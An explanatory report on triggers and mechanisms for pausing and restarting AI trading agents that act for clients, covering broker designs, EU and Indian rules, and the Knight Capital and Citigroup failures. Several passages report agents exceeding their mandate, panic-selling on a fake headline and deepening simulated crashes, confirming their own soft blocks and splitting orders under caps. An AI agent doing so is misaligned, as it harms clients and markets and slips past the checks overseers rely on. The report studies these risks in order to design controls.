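# Pausing and reauthorising autonomous agents that trade for clients

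## Agents that trade for clients, and who is involved

An autonomous trading agent is software that chooses and sends orders for a client without a person deciding each one. The newest agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. A client or an investment firm gives the agent a mandate, which is a set of instructions and limits on what it may do with the account. Brokers only started connecting these agents to customers' accounts in early 2026, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). Nobody has yet settled what should make an agent stop trading, what stopping should involve, or who must agree before it starts again.

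### Agents, algorithms and robo-advisers

A client might start with $425,000 at a target split of 60% shares and 40% bonds. If the shares gain about 29% and the bonds stay flat, the portfolio will be worth $500,000, with $330,000 in shares and $170,000 in bonds. The split is then 66/34, and restoring it to 60/40 means selling $30,000 of shares and buying $30,000 of bonds.

A conventional trading algorithm could handle the selling. A trader decides on the $30,000 sale, then picks a program that splits it into, say, ten equal orders and sends one every half hour. Many algorithms also choose when to buy and sell, using a formula that a programmer wrote in advance. A robo-adviser is an online service that applies set rules to a whole portfolio. If its rule is to rebalance whenever a check finds shares more than five percentage points off target, a 66% holding in shares triggers rebalancing, and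 two clients with identical holdings get identical orders.

With an agent, the client might type "keep me near 60/40, but don't sell into a panic". The model then has to judge whether today counts as a panic, which funds to sell and how quickly. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, say agents differ from ordinary algorithmic trading in their ability to adapt and to use language and context. This flexibility also makes them less consistent. Adoni describes recent public contests in which AI models traded real money. Most of the models lost money and traded too much, and their decisions varied widely even with identical instructions.

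In practice, the distinction between fixed-rule software and autonomous agents is not always clear. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US retail broker, includes a sample prompt to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls 2% or more in a day. That is a fixed rule, although a language model still has to interpret it and act on it each time. Approval settings also complicate the distinction. If the client has to approve every order, a person decides each trade, and the software becomes an autonomous trading agent only once the client switches approvals off.

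### How FINRA describes agents and their risks

In *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, describes AI agents as systems "capable of autonomously performing and completing tasks on behalf of a user". They plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming", unlike the robo-adviser with its five-point rule. Ruppert, who co-leads FINRA's work on generative AI, sorts the agents that brokers are exploring into six types in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. One is the "trade execution agent", which analyses market conditions, generates strategies and carries out transactions under varying degrees of human oversight.

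FINRA lists seven risks:

- **Autonomy.** The agent may act with no person checking or approving the action.
- **Scope and authority.** It may go beyond what the user allowed or meant to allow. Told to rebalance, the example client's agent might also swap one bond fund for another.
- **Auditability.** Reasoning that runs over many steps can leave nobody able to trace why the agent sold what it sold.
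- **Data sensitivity.** It may store, disclose or misuse private information.
- **Domain knowledge.** A general-purpose model may not know the trade well enough. It could overlook, for instance, that selling shares at a profit in a taxable account creates a tax bill.
- **Rewards.** A badly designed reward function may steer the agent towards results that hurt investors, firms or markets.
- **General faults of generative AI.** Bias, invented output and privacy problems all carry over.

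FINRA gives no incident counts with this list, so it shows what could go wrong but not how often. The list adds no new rules, since FINRA's existing rules apply to agents as they do to any other tool. Scope and auditability probably matter most for pausing, because somebody needs to catch an agent that has gone beyond its mandate, and an agent whose reasoning nobody can trace is hard to clear for a restart.

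### The path of one order

Suppose the example client has connected an agent to a Robinhood account and told it to restore the 60/40 split. The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use external services. An early version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the commands this connection gives the agent.

The agent first fetches the portfolio, the open positions and live quotes. It sends this data to the AI model provider, the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model processes the data and returns a command to sell $30,000 of a share fund. Robinhood's list of commands includes one that simulates an order and returns warnings, and a separate one that places the order.

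The order then goes to the broker, which runs pre-trade controls before the order reaches the market. These check whether the account holds the shares, whether the security is open for trading, and whether the price and size are plausible. They run on the broker's machines, so they work the same way however the model reached its decision. That independence matters because the agent's own software may have no comparable checks. Wang and Saxena audited the released code of seven academic trading agents and found that none enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. This was research code with no working link to a market, so commercial agents may well do better.

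An order that passes goes to an exchange or to a market maker, a trading firm that buys and sells on its own account and pays the broker for customer orders. The Information, a technology news outlet, points out that market makers may pay less for agents' orders if agents react to news faster than people do, or more if the agents' strategies are easy to predict.

Once the sale goes through, the client gets a notification and the agent can send the second order, for $30,000 of a bond fund that trades like a share. US share trades settle on the next business day, when the securities and cash change hands. A clearing firm handles settlement, and a custodian holds the assets afterwards. At Robinhood, one affiliate, Robinhood Securities, does both.

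An order can be cancelled only until it fills, and switching off the agent may not cancel its open orders. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, pre-release terms for employees testing its in-app agent, disabling the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received.

This chain has no adviser. Robinhood classes the account as self-directed and treats the agent's decisions as the client's own. Its managed portfolios come from a different company in the group, Robinhood Asset Management, which is a registered investment adviser.

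### Three arrangements

The same $30,000 sale can involve quite different parties, depending on who runs the agent and where the assets sit.

| | Firm's agent under a discretionary mandate | Client's agent at a broker | Agent with a crypto wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the mandate | Client and adviser, by contract | Client, through settings and prompts | Client, through prompts and wallet rules |
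| Who runs the agent | The adviser | The client, or the broker if the agent is in its app | The client or a software developer |
| Who checks each order | The adviser, then the broker | The broker | Nobody, unless the wallet has limits |
| Who holds the assets | A custodian | The broker or its clearing firm | Whoever controls the key |
| When a trade settles | Next business day for US shares | Next business day for US shares | As part of the trade |

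A discretionary mandate gives an investment firm the power to trade for a client without asking each time. The contract might set the 60/40 target, a permitted range around it and a list of eligible funds. It usually lets the firm trade but not withdraw money. The firm's staff configure and monitor the agent, and the client may first learn of the $30,000 sale from a statement. There is little public evidence on how many firms use agents this way. Ruppert reports that agents at FINRA's member firms are only moving from discussion into early deployment, and FINRA found that these firms' most common use of generative AI is summarising documents and extracting information. But FINRA oversees brokers, and many discretionary mandates are with advisers it does not oversee.

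When clients connect their own agents to a broker, that professional layer is absent. The client writes the mandate, often as a few lines of chat, and is the only person watching the agent. The agent's orders still go through the broker, which can refuse them or cut the connection.

A crypto wallet removes the broker as well. The wallet holds a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from a blockchain address. An agent with access to the key can sign a trade and send it directly to a decentralised exchange, a program on the blockchain that swaps one token for another. The network checks that the signature is valid and the balance is sufficient, but not whether the trade suits the client or fits the mandate. Normally, no one can reverse the trade. Any limit has to come from the agent's software or the wallet, which might cap daily spending or allow only certain tokens.

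Trading of this kind is no longer marginal. Robinhood launched its own blockchain in July 2026, and decentralised exchanges on it have since handled more than $100 billion of trades, according to the Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). That figure covers both human and automated traders.

### What brokers offer now

Several brokers now let customers connect an outside agent. Adoni names ThinkMarkets, IG Group and eToro alongside Robinhood, and found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms with MCP connections accept Anthropic's Claude. Webull does too, according to the comparison site Finder, and its agents can trade futures and event contracts. Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps. The head of ThinkMarkets told Adoni that most people use its connector for analysis and research, although the trading volume it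 generates is rising.

Robinhood is the best documented case. According to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026), it had about 27 million funded customers when it opened to agents on 27 May 2026. Under the design Robinhood (2026) announced that day, the customer opens a separate account, deposits money and connects an agent, which can trade only with that money. An outside agent can still read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, as Robinhood explains in its overview. An agent with a small account could therefore see that the example client's whole portfolio had drifted to 66/34 but be unable to correct it, because it would have to sell $30,000 of shares and can sell only those in its own account.

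At launch, agents could trade only shares. The Information reported that options followed soon afterwards, and Finder, citing Robinhood's documentation, now lists shares, options and crypto. Robinhood's current product page, *Put institutional power to work*, carries risk disclosures for both options and crypto, which is consistent with Finder's list. Agents still cannot transfer crypto out of the account or place options orders that combine several contracts.

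In September, Robinhood moved agents into its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers no longer need outside software and can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Robinhood therefore now runs the software around the model, whereas in May it provided only the connection. In its 29 September announcement of the change, Robinhood (2026) reported more than 150,000 customers with agentic accounts, the latest count on its own pages. Finder gives a later figure of about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion traded, and attributes both numbers to Robinhood.

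These totals count accounts opened, so they include customers who approve every trade and perhaps some who never trade. According to 金融界, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on the October call that agentic accounts held more than $250 million. That is only about $1,200 to $1,700 per customer. If Finder's trading figure is right, customers have traded more than six times that $250 million in about five months, though options may inflate the total. By comparison, the example client's rebalance comes to 12% of the portfolio, counting both the sale and the purchase. Most early users seem to be experimenting with active trading using modest sums, and handing over a whole portfolio is probably still rare.

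The controls mostly depend on the customer. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade, shows a live activity feed and lets the customer disconnect the agent with one tap. Approval of each trade is on by default for in-app agents. The separate account caps the money at stake, but neither the May nor the September announcement mentions a level of loss or trading at which the agent stops by itself. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It also plans a feature called Loops, which turns a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent repeats around the clock. Robinhood suggests using it, for example, to look for trades overnight while the customer sleeps.

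## What a pause stops and what it leaves running

Pausing an agent can mean anything from holding one order for review to selling everything in the account. The table lists seven measures, roughly from mildest to most severe. A resting order is one that is waiting in the market for someone to trade at its price. A hedge is a position that offsets losses on another.

| Measure | New orders | Resting orders | Open positions | Hedges |
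|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft block | Holds one order and warns; an authorised person can release it | Leaves them | Leaves them | Delays a hedge if that is the order it holds |
| Hard block | Rejects one order; neither the agent nor the person trading can override it | Leaves them | Leaves them | Prevents a hedge that exceeds the limit |
| Demotion | Lets the agent propose orders, but a person must approve each one | Leaves them | Leaves them | Makes every adjustment wait for a person |
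| Reduce-only mode | Accepts only orders that close or shrink a position | Leaves them, unless the broker also cancels those that would open positions | Lets the agent shrink them | Lets the agent close a hedge but not open or renew one |
| Stop on new orders | Rejects all of them | Leaves them, so they can still fill | Leaves them | Prevents any adjustment, even as a hedge expires |
| Kill function | Needs a separate stop to keep more from arriving | Cancels some or all | Leaves them | Can cancel protective orders along with the rest |
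| Forced sale | Sends only orders that close positions | Usually cancels them first | Closes them | Closes these too |

Soft and hard blocks act on a single order, and the agent can carry on with the next one. The other measures restrict the agent or the whole account. The ranking is only rough. A kill function cancels resting orders, which a stop on new orders leaves in place, but it does not by itself prevent the agent from sending more. Even a mild measure like demotion works like a full stop until morning if the client is asleep.

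### Soft and hard blocks

In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must follow a technical standard known as RTS 6. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, issued by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in February 2026, explains how ESMA expects these firms to block orders. Though not binding itself, the briefing interprets binding rules. Firms must have hard blocks on an order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages they send. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks with lower thresholds, which give a warning before an order reaches the hard limit.

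ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it, even if it stops the order at first. The block is there to catch the trader's mistakes, and a trader who has made a mistake usually thinks the order is correct. ESMA also says traders should not be able to get round a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the order. If the example client's broker rejected any order above $20,000, the agent's $30,000 sale would fail, but ten sales of $3,000 would each pass. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to the original order and the running total as well as to each slice.

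Under the adopted text of RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016, a firm can still submit an order stopped by a hard block in exceptional circumstances. The exception covers one specific trade, and the risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 exposed the weakness of soft blocks, which a trader can override. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion by typing the order's value into the field for the number of units, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024). The system put 711 warnings in one pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader overrode all the soft ones. The firm's controls stopped $255 billion, nearly all of it through two hard blocks, but the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm,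 which sold $1.4 billion of shares (FCA, 2024). The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* adds that no hard block applied to the order's total value; such a block would have stopped the entire order.

AI agents add a further difficulty because software can confirm a soft block as easily as a person can. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes the connection that the US broker tastytrade offers to agents. Each order needs a code from a trial run, but the same agent requests the code and uses it, within 60 seconds. This can catch an order that changes between the two steps, but it does not show the order to a person.

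### The kill function

Under Article 12 of RTS 6, an investment firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately in an emergency, including clients' orders, at every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. It needs that information to stop one faulty agent without cancelling everyone else's orders.

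ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that firms do not need a single button that covers all their systems. They can combine switches with written procedures, provided that one decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them. The *Emergency Controls* page built by CQG, a trading software company, lets users cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and limit the cancellation to buy or sell orders.

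Article 12 covers only unfilled orders. Suppose the example client's agent is selling the $30,000 of shares in ten slices, has completed six, and has the seventh resting in the market. The kill function cancels the seventh slice but does not reverse the $18,000 of sales already made. The agent could also resend that slice a moment later.

Other parts of RTS 6 fill some of these gaps. Article 14 requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. Article 15, though written for conventional algorithms, already requires both an automatic stop and a human restart. Once a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

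A stop on new orders has the opposite gap, since it leaves resting orders in place. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a study of controls for autonomous trading agents, uses such a stop. It rejects an account's new orders when cancellations exceed 90% of accepted orders over the previous half hour, if the account has had at least 20 accepted orders. The agent can always cancel orders, but one of the study's size checks runs only when the agent submits an order and is not repeated if the market changes. An order for twice the number of shares available near the current price could pass the check. If four-fifths of those shares then disappeared, the resting order would be ten times the number left.

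### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software went wrong, and the firm had no quick way to stop it. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July, Knight had installed new code on its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. Knight had also moved the part of the program that counted completed shares, so the old function could no longer detect when an order was filled.

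After the market opened, 212 ordinary customer orders set off the old function, which kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. On average, each minute of delay added almost $150 million to these positions.

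An internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the open, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

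Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to find the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would probably have done little, because Knight's orders were filling in huge numbers and the router would have replaced any that the firm cancelled. Knight needed an automatic stop on new orders, tied to the size of its positions. It already had a similar control in one trading group, where some strategies shut down automatically once they exceeded their loss limits.

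After the router stopped, Knight was still exposed to losses on more than $6.6 billion of unwanted positions, and it eventually lost over $460 million on them. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### Positions left unmanaged

A pause during the example client's rebalance can cause a much smaller version of the same problem. If the pause takes effect after the agent sells $30,000 of shares but before it buys the bonds, the client has $300,000 in shares, $170,000 in bonds and $30,000 in cash, a split of 60/34/6. There is little danger in this, since the shares are on target and the cash will not fall in price. But the client did not ask for 6% in cash, and misses $900 of gains if bonds rise 3% before the pause ends.

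The kind of pause determines whether the agent can finish the trade. Under demotion, the client can approve the bond purchase. Reduce-only mode blocks the purchase because it enlarges a position, even though it completes a trade that lowers the portfolio's overall risk. A forced sale would turn the other $470,000 into cash as well and could create a large tax bill.

A pause can do more harm when a position needs regular attention. Suppose the client's $300,000 in shares consists of 3,000 shares of a fund at $100 each, and the agent protects them with put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. The agent holds 30 puts with a $95 strike and replaces them every month as they expire. With the puts in place, the client can lose at most $5 a share, or $15,000, plus the cost of the puts.

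Suppose a pause begins on Thursday and the puts expire on Friday. The pause leaves the puts in place until they expire, but the agent cannot replace them. A stop on new orders blocks the purchase, and so does reduce-only mode, because buying a put opens a new position. If the fund then falls to $80, the client loses $60,000. With new puts at the same strike, the loss would have been $15,000 plus the cost of those puts.

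A stop-loss, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, can disappear in a similar way. If the agent's own software watches the price and sends the sell order, pausing the agent turns the stop-loss off. If the stop-loss is an order resting at the broker, it survives a block on new orders but not a kill function that cancels all orders. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena recommend cancelling only "non-essential" resting orders during a shock, which would allow protective ones to stay in place.

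Somebody therefore has to look after the account during a pause. Article 14 of RTS 6 requires investment firms to have "alternative arrangements" for managing outstanding orders and positions, but clients who run their own agents may have no plan unless they write one. At a minimum, they would need a list of hedges with their expiry dates and someone who can place trades by hand.

### AllPath's design

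A pause can take away some of the agent's powers without freezing the account. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that works this way. It has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses live market prices but no real money.

In AllPath, ordinary code checks each strategy's rules against live prices every 15 to 60 minutes and can place some orders without approval. Each night, a language model reviews the day and proposes changes to the strategies, such as a different stop-loss price. In the system's autonomous setting, these changes take effect immediately if they pass automatic checks.

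A drawdown limit restricts that freedom. If the account falls more than a set fraction below its peak, a circuit breaker demotes the agent, and a person has to approve each change the nightly review proposes. Trading continues, so the existing stop-losses keep working. Only a person can reset the breaker, even if the account recovers. Zhang also lists the breaker as a backstop for automatic share orders and option purchases, but describes only its effect on strategy changes. The breaker never tripped during the trial, so how well it would work in a real loss is unknown.

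AllPath also limits the value of each order, the number of trades per day and the amount at stake in options. The value limits never block an order that closes an option position. Zhang argues that closing a position reduces risk, and that a control that can stop the owner from doing so is itself a hazard. But the daily trade limit still applies to these orders, so on a busy day the owner could still be unable to close a position.

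The exemption does not help when an order fails for another reason. During one outage, AllPath sold the shares in a position but could not close the related options for two and a half hours, because a program it relied on was missing. The system only holds options it has bought, so it could not have lost more than those options were worth. If it had sold options instead, the same delay could have led to far larger losses.

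### When closing a position adds risk

Reduce-only mode, like AllPath's exemption, is based on the assumption that closing a position makes the account safer. That is usually right, but it can be badly wrong. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) uses the same assumption in its design for agents in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Once drawdown passes a threshold, the agent can no longer open positions but can still close them.

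A panic sale is one exception. The example client told the agent not to sell into a panic, but reduce-only mode would let it sell all $330,000 of shares, because each sale shrinks a position.

Wang and Saxena gave three language models a 300-share position and a fake headline about an investigation into the company. Two models sold every time and the third sold in 77% of cases, and each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares. The researchers then put 400 agents that behaved this way into a simulated market. The headline pushed the price down almost 10% before it recovered, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings. Reduce-only mode would have allowed these sales too.

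Closing one leg of a hedge can also increase the risk. In an example from Wang and Saxena's study of options agents, a trader sells a put with a $100 strike, buys another with a $95 strike, and collects a net $1 a share. If the share price collapses, the trader has to buy at $100 but can sell at $95. The loss is $5 a share minus the $1 collected, or $400 on a contract of 100 shares.

Suppose the agent now sells the $95 put. This closes a position, so reduce-only mode allows it. But the trader must still buy at $100 and no longer has a guaranteed price at which to sell. If the shares become worthless, the loss is $9,900 per contract minus whatever the sale of the put brought in, which is up to 25 times the worst-case loss before the sale.

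Under a better test, the broker would calculate the largest possible loss on the whole account with and without the closing order, and reject the order if it raised that loss. The agent would then have to close both puts together or start with the $100 one. This test would not catch the panic sale, because selling shares reduces the most the client can lose. Requiring a person to approve large sales would work better for that sale, as long as someone is available.

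An order placed for a sound reason can still be unsafe. The Citigroup trader was attempting a routine hedge, according to Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, but the resulting sales caused flash crashes in Europe before the trader cancelled the order about ten minutes later. An exemption for orders that reduce risk should therefore still include checks on price and size.

### Halting or selling

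Forced sale requires positions to be closed, rather than just letting the agent close them. Alongside its freeze, the agent in *Beyond Forecasting* has a rule that closes any position whose loss exceeds a fixed fraction of what the position cost. This can be a reasonable way to limit a single client's losses, and a small sale will barely move the price.

When many agents hold the same stock, forced sales can trigger more forced sales. Wang and Saxena compared two responses to a 3% loss in their simulated market. When agents stopped trading after the loss, a crash that began elsewhere took the price down 9.2% with 400 agents in the market, the same as with none. Without any controls, agents based on one of the models had deepened that crash to 17.3%. When a stop-loss sold the agents' positions instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed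 more agents past their own loss limits.

The simulation somewhat favours halting. In most runs the asset's true value never changes, and some traders always buy when the price is below it, so anyone who waits sees a recovery. The researchers also tested an 8% fall in the true value. Without controls, the agents' owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held on. With loss limits that halted the agents and an automatic freeze on orders after sharp price falls, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. But a client with a halted agent would still bear the 8% loss, and one who had borrowed to invest might not be able to wait, since the broker could sell the shares to recover its loan.

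## Triggers based on order size, turnover and loss

The simplest triggers for a pause use figures a broker already has, such as the size of an order and the value of the account (cash plus holdings at current prices). The table lists seven such triggers.

| Trigger | Formula | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value | Value of one order ÷ account value | An extra zero or the wrong units | A large trade split into small orders |
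| Cumulative turnover | All purchases and sales in a period ÷ account value at the start | Constant trading, or a stream of small orders | One bad trade within the limit |
| Concentration | Value of one holding ÷ account value | Piling into a single stock | Several holdings that fall together |
| Daily loss | (Opening value + net deposits − current value) ÷ opening value | A sudden loss | A slow loss over many days |
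| Drawdown | 1 − (performance index ÷ its highest level so far) | Losses that build up | A fault that has not yet lost money |
| Message rate | Orders, changes and cancellations ÷ length of the time window | Runaway software | A slow agent placing bad orders |
| Repeated execution | Times a strategy has run since a person last reset it | A strategy stuck in a loop | A mistake that looks different each time |

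EU rules cover some of these triggers. ESMA expects firms to apply five controls to every instrument their algorithms trade: price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, message limits and limits on repeated execution. A price collar rejects an order priced outside a set range. Order value is an amount of money, and order volume is a number of shares. Firms need limits on both because a trader can confuse the two, as a Citigroup trader did.

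Turnover, concentration, daily loss and drawdown are not on that list. RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), covers them in more general terms, requiring firms to set limits on market and credit risk and to monitor their exposure continuously after trades. Neither document gives a figure for any of these limits, so each firm chooses its own.

The EU controls apply to orders sent to trading venues. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, points out that many firms managing clients' money have no direct connection to a venue. An adviser's agent may therefore trade under whatever limits its broker sets.

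### Order size and turnover

If the example client's broker caps each order at 5% of the account, or $25,000, a hard block rejects the $30,000 share sale but allows two orders of $15,000. The agent might split the sale this way without trying to evade the limit, since sending smaller orders is the obvious response to a message that an order is too large.

ESMA's rule on sliced orders solves part of this problem. The running total of the slices, which ESMA calls child orders, must not exceed the original, or parent, order. This also guards against loops. If an algorithm has to sell $30,000 in ten slices, an eleventh slice of $3,000 takes the total past $30,000 and fails the check. Knight's router had no working check of this kind.

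But the broker needs a parent order to compare a running total with. If an agent splits a $30,000 sale into two separate $15,000 orders, the broker may see no record that they came from a single decision. The broker therefore needs a second limit on everything the agent trades in a given period. RTS 6 requires firms to count each order towards their limits as soon as they send it. If the broker counted only completed trades, the agent could send ten orders before the first one filled and counted towards the limit.

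The cumulative limit has to be high enough for the agent to carry out the mandate. The client's rebalance has a turnover of 12%, so a daily limit of 10% would allow the sale and then block the bond purchase. Rebalancing always requires turnover of twice the drift, so a portfolio ten points off target would need 20%.

The 5% cap on single orders has a similar flaw. If the agent rebalances only when shares are more than five points off target, every rebalancing sale will exceed 5% of the account. The cap would block these sales, which the client hired the agent to make, unless the agent split them into smaller orders.

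If a 12% daily turnover limit resets each morning, the agent can trade 12% of the account just before the market closes and another 12% when it reopens. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. But an agent that used its full 12% every trading day would still trade about 30 times the account's value in a year, so the client also needs a monthly or yearly limit.

Order value can also understate risk. In the hedging example, the agent bought 30 puts with a $95 strike. If it instead sold 30 such puts for $1 a share, the order would be worth $3,000, or 0.6% of the account, but the client could have to buy $285,000 of shares.

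The effect of a concentration limit depends on what counts as one holding. The client's target includes $300,000 in a share fund, which is 60% of the account but may be spread over hundreds of companies. A 10% cap would rule out the mandate if it applied to every holding, but not if it applied only to single companies. Even the narrower cap would allow ten technology stocks at 6% each, which could all fall on the same day.

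FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists concentration limits for complex or risky products and alerts for excessive trading among the effective practices observed at brokers. It does not suggest a threshold for either, and both concern recommendations to retail customers rather than trades by agents.

### Daily loss and drawdown

A daily loss trigger of 3% would pause the example client's agent after a loss of $15,000. If bonds stay flat, a fall of about 4.5% in the client's $330,000 of shares would cause that loss. The trigger would fire even if the agent had not traded all day, because the formula does not distinguish market losses from losses caused by the agent's decisions.

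One way to separate losses caused by the agent from losses caused by the market is to compare the account with the same portfolio left untouched. If the untouched portfolio lost 3% and the account lost 3.2%, the agent's trades account for only 0.2 percentage points of the loss. A trigger based on that difference would not fire during most market falls. The client may still want a trigger on the total loss, since a falling market can be a good reason to check on an agent that is working properly.

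A daily loss trigger does not catch slow losses. An account that loses 1% a day for ten days is down 9.6% without ever reaching a 3% daily limit. A 10% drawdown limit would be triggered on the eleventh day if the losses continued at that rate.

Drawdown needs more care than the other formulas because clients move money in and out. Suppose the account is at its peak of $500,000 and the client withdraws $100,000. The balance falls to $400,000, which looks like a 20% drawdown although the agent has lost nothing. A trigger based on the raw balance would pause the agent.

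The remedy is to track performance with an index that ignores cash flows. The index starts at 100, and each day's calculation is:

New index = old index × (closing value − net deposits) ÷ previous closing value

A withdrawal counts as a negative deposit. If a client withdraws $100,000 from a $500,000 account, the calculation that day is 100 × ($400,000 + $100,000) ÷ $500,000, so the index stays at 100 and the drawdown is zero. If the remaining $400,000 then falls to $380,000, the index drops to 95 and the drawdown is 5%, compared with 24% if it were calculated from the raw balance.

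Deposits cause the more dangerous error because they hide losses. If the agent loses $100,000 of the original $500,000 and the client then deposits $100,000, the raw balance returns to its peak and the drawdown appears to be zero. The index, at 80, correctly shows a drawdown of 20%.

The 3% and 10% limits used here are illustrative. Wang and Saxena's simulation also used a 3% loss limit, but a simulated market cannot show what level suits a real account. Zhang's trial of AllPath does not show this either, because its drawdown breaker never tripped.

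### Message rates and repeated orders

A message limit counts every new order, change and cancellation. It works well against software that runs out of control. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, far more than a client's rebalancing agent would need.

A language model often takes several seconds to produce an order, so an agent can do a lot of damage without approaching a rate limit designed for fast algorithms. One bad order a minute adds up to 390 in a US trading day. A rate limit also doesn't restrict the size of each order. At ten orders a second and $3,000 an order, an agent could trade the whole value of the example client's account in 17 seconds.

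Limits on repeated execution suit mistakes that build up slowly. An agent following Robinhood's sample prompt, which is to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% in a day, could keep buying as the price declines. With a limit of five purchases, the agent would stop after spending $500 and wait for the client.

ESMA allows firms to omit this control for a strategy with no pre-set repetition if they justify the omission in their yearly self-assessment. An AI agent can make the same mistake many times even if it makes each decision afresh and so might seem to qualify. A simple alternative is to count the agent's orders in the same security and direction since a person last checked it.

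AllPath uses the strictest version of this limit, letting each trading rule fire only once before a person has to rearm it. During the trial, the broker's system returned success messages without order numbers. AllPath recorded these orders as submitted, so five rules used up their single firing on trades that never happened. The operator found the error by reading the log. Zhang's fix treats any reply without an order number as a failure.

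### India's limit of ten orders a second

India has set one of the few explicit thresholds for retail clients. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, a February 2025 circular from the country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), covers algorithms that send orders through a broker's programming interface. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them with the exchange only if the algorithms exceed a certain number of orders per second. SEBI left the number to a forum of brokers.

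The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) published its order-rate threshold in May 2025. Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading* gives the threshold as ten orders per second on each exchange. Brokers must monitor orders in real time and reject those above the threshold unless they come from a registered algorithm. SEBI (2025) postponed the start from August to October 2025 after brokers and software vendors asked for more time, and brokers then had until April 2026 to comply in full.

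According to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), every order a client sends through the interface counts as an algorithmic order and needs a tag, even when the client sends fewer than ten a second. Algorithms also cannot send market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. For registered algorithms, the tag identifies the individual algorithm, so the exchange can stop that one alone. SEBI expects this kill switch to act automatically on pre-defined conditions, but its circular does not specify them.

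Neither SEBI's circular nor NSE's FAQ gives a reason for setting the threshold at ten orders a second, so the number is best treated as a convention. One user in the forum thread *SEBI's latest algo trading rules* asked why NSE had set it so low, and claimed that three brokers allowed 20, 25 and 50 orders a second. The broker Wealthy notes that the exchange may revise the threshold by giving notice to the market.

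SEBI's limit for commodity derivatives has a clearer basis. It rose from 20 orders per second in 2016 to 100 in 2018 and 120 in 2022, according to SEBI's *Revision in Orders Per Second limit for algorithmic trading* (2022). Exchanges can ask to raise it further if their systems can still handle at least four times the peak order load. That standard protects the exchange's computers and has little to do with whether an algorithm is harming its owner. SEBI measures compliance over a rolling five seconds, so an algorithm could send 600 orders in one second if it then sent none for four.

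AI agents are hard to place in this scheme. The route for self-written algorithms is only for investors who can program, and a client who types instructions to a ready-made agent has probably not written an algorithm in NSE's sense. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that NSE has warned brokers not to classify ordinary clients as "tech-savvy" so that they can use this route. Clients who use it must sign an undertaking that they qualify, and must give up access to the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. Brokers that fail to collect the undertaking may have to pay ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000.

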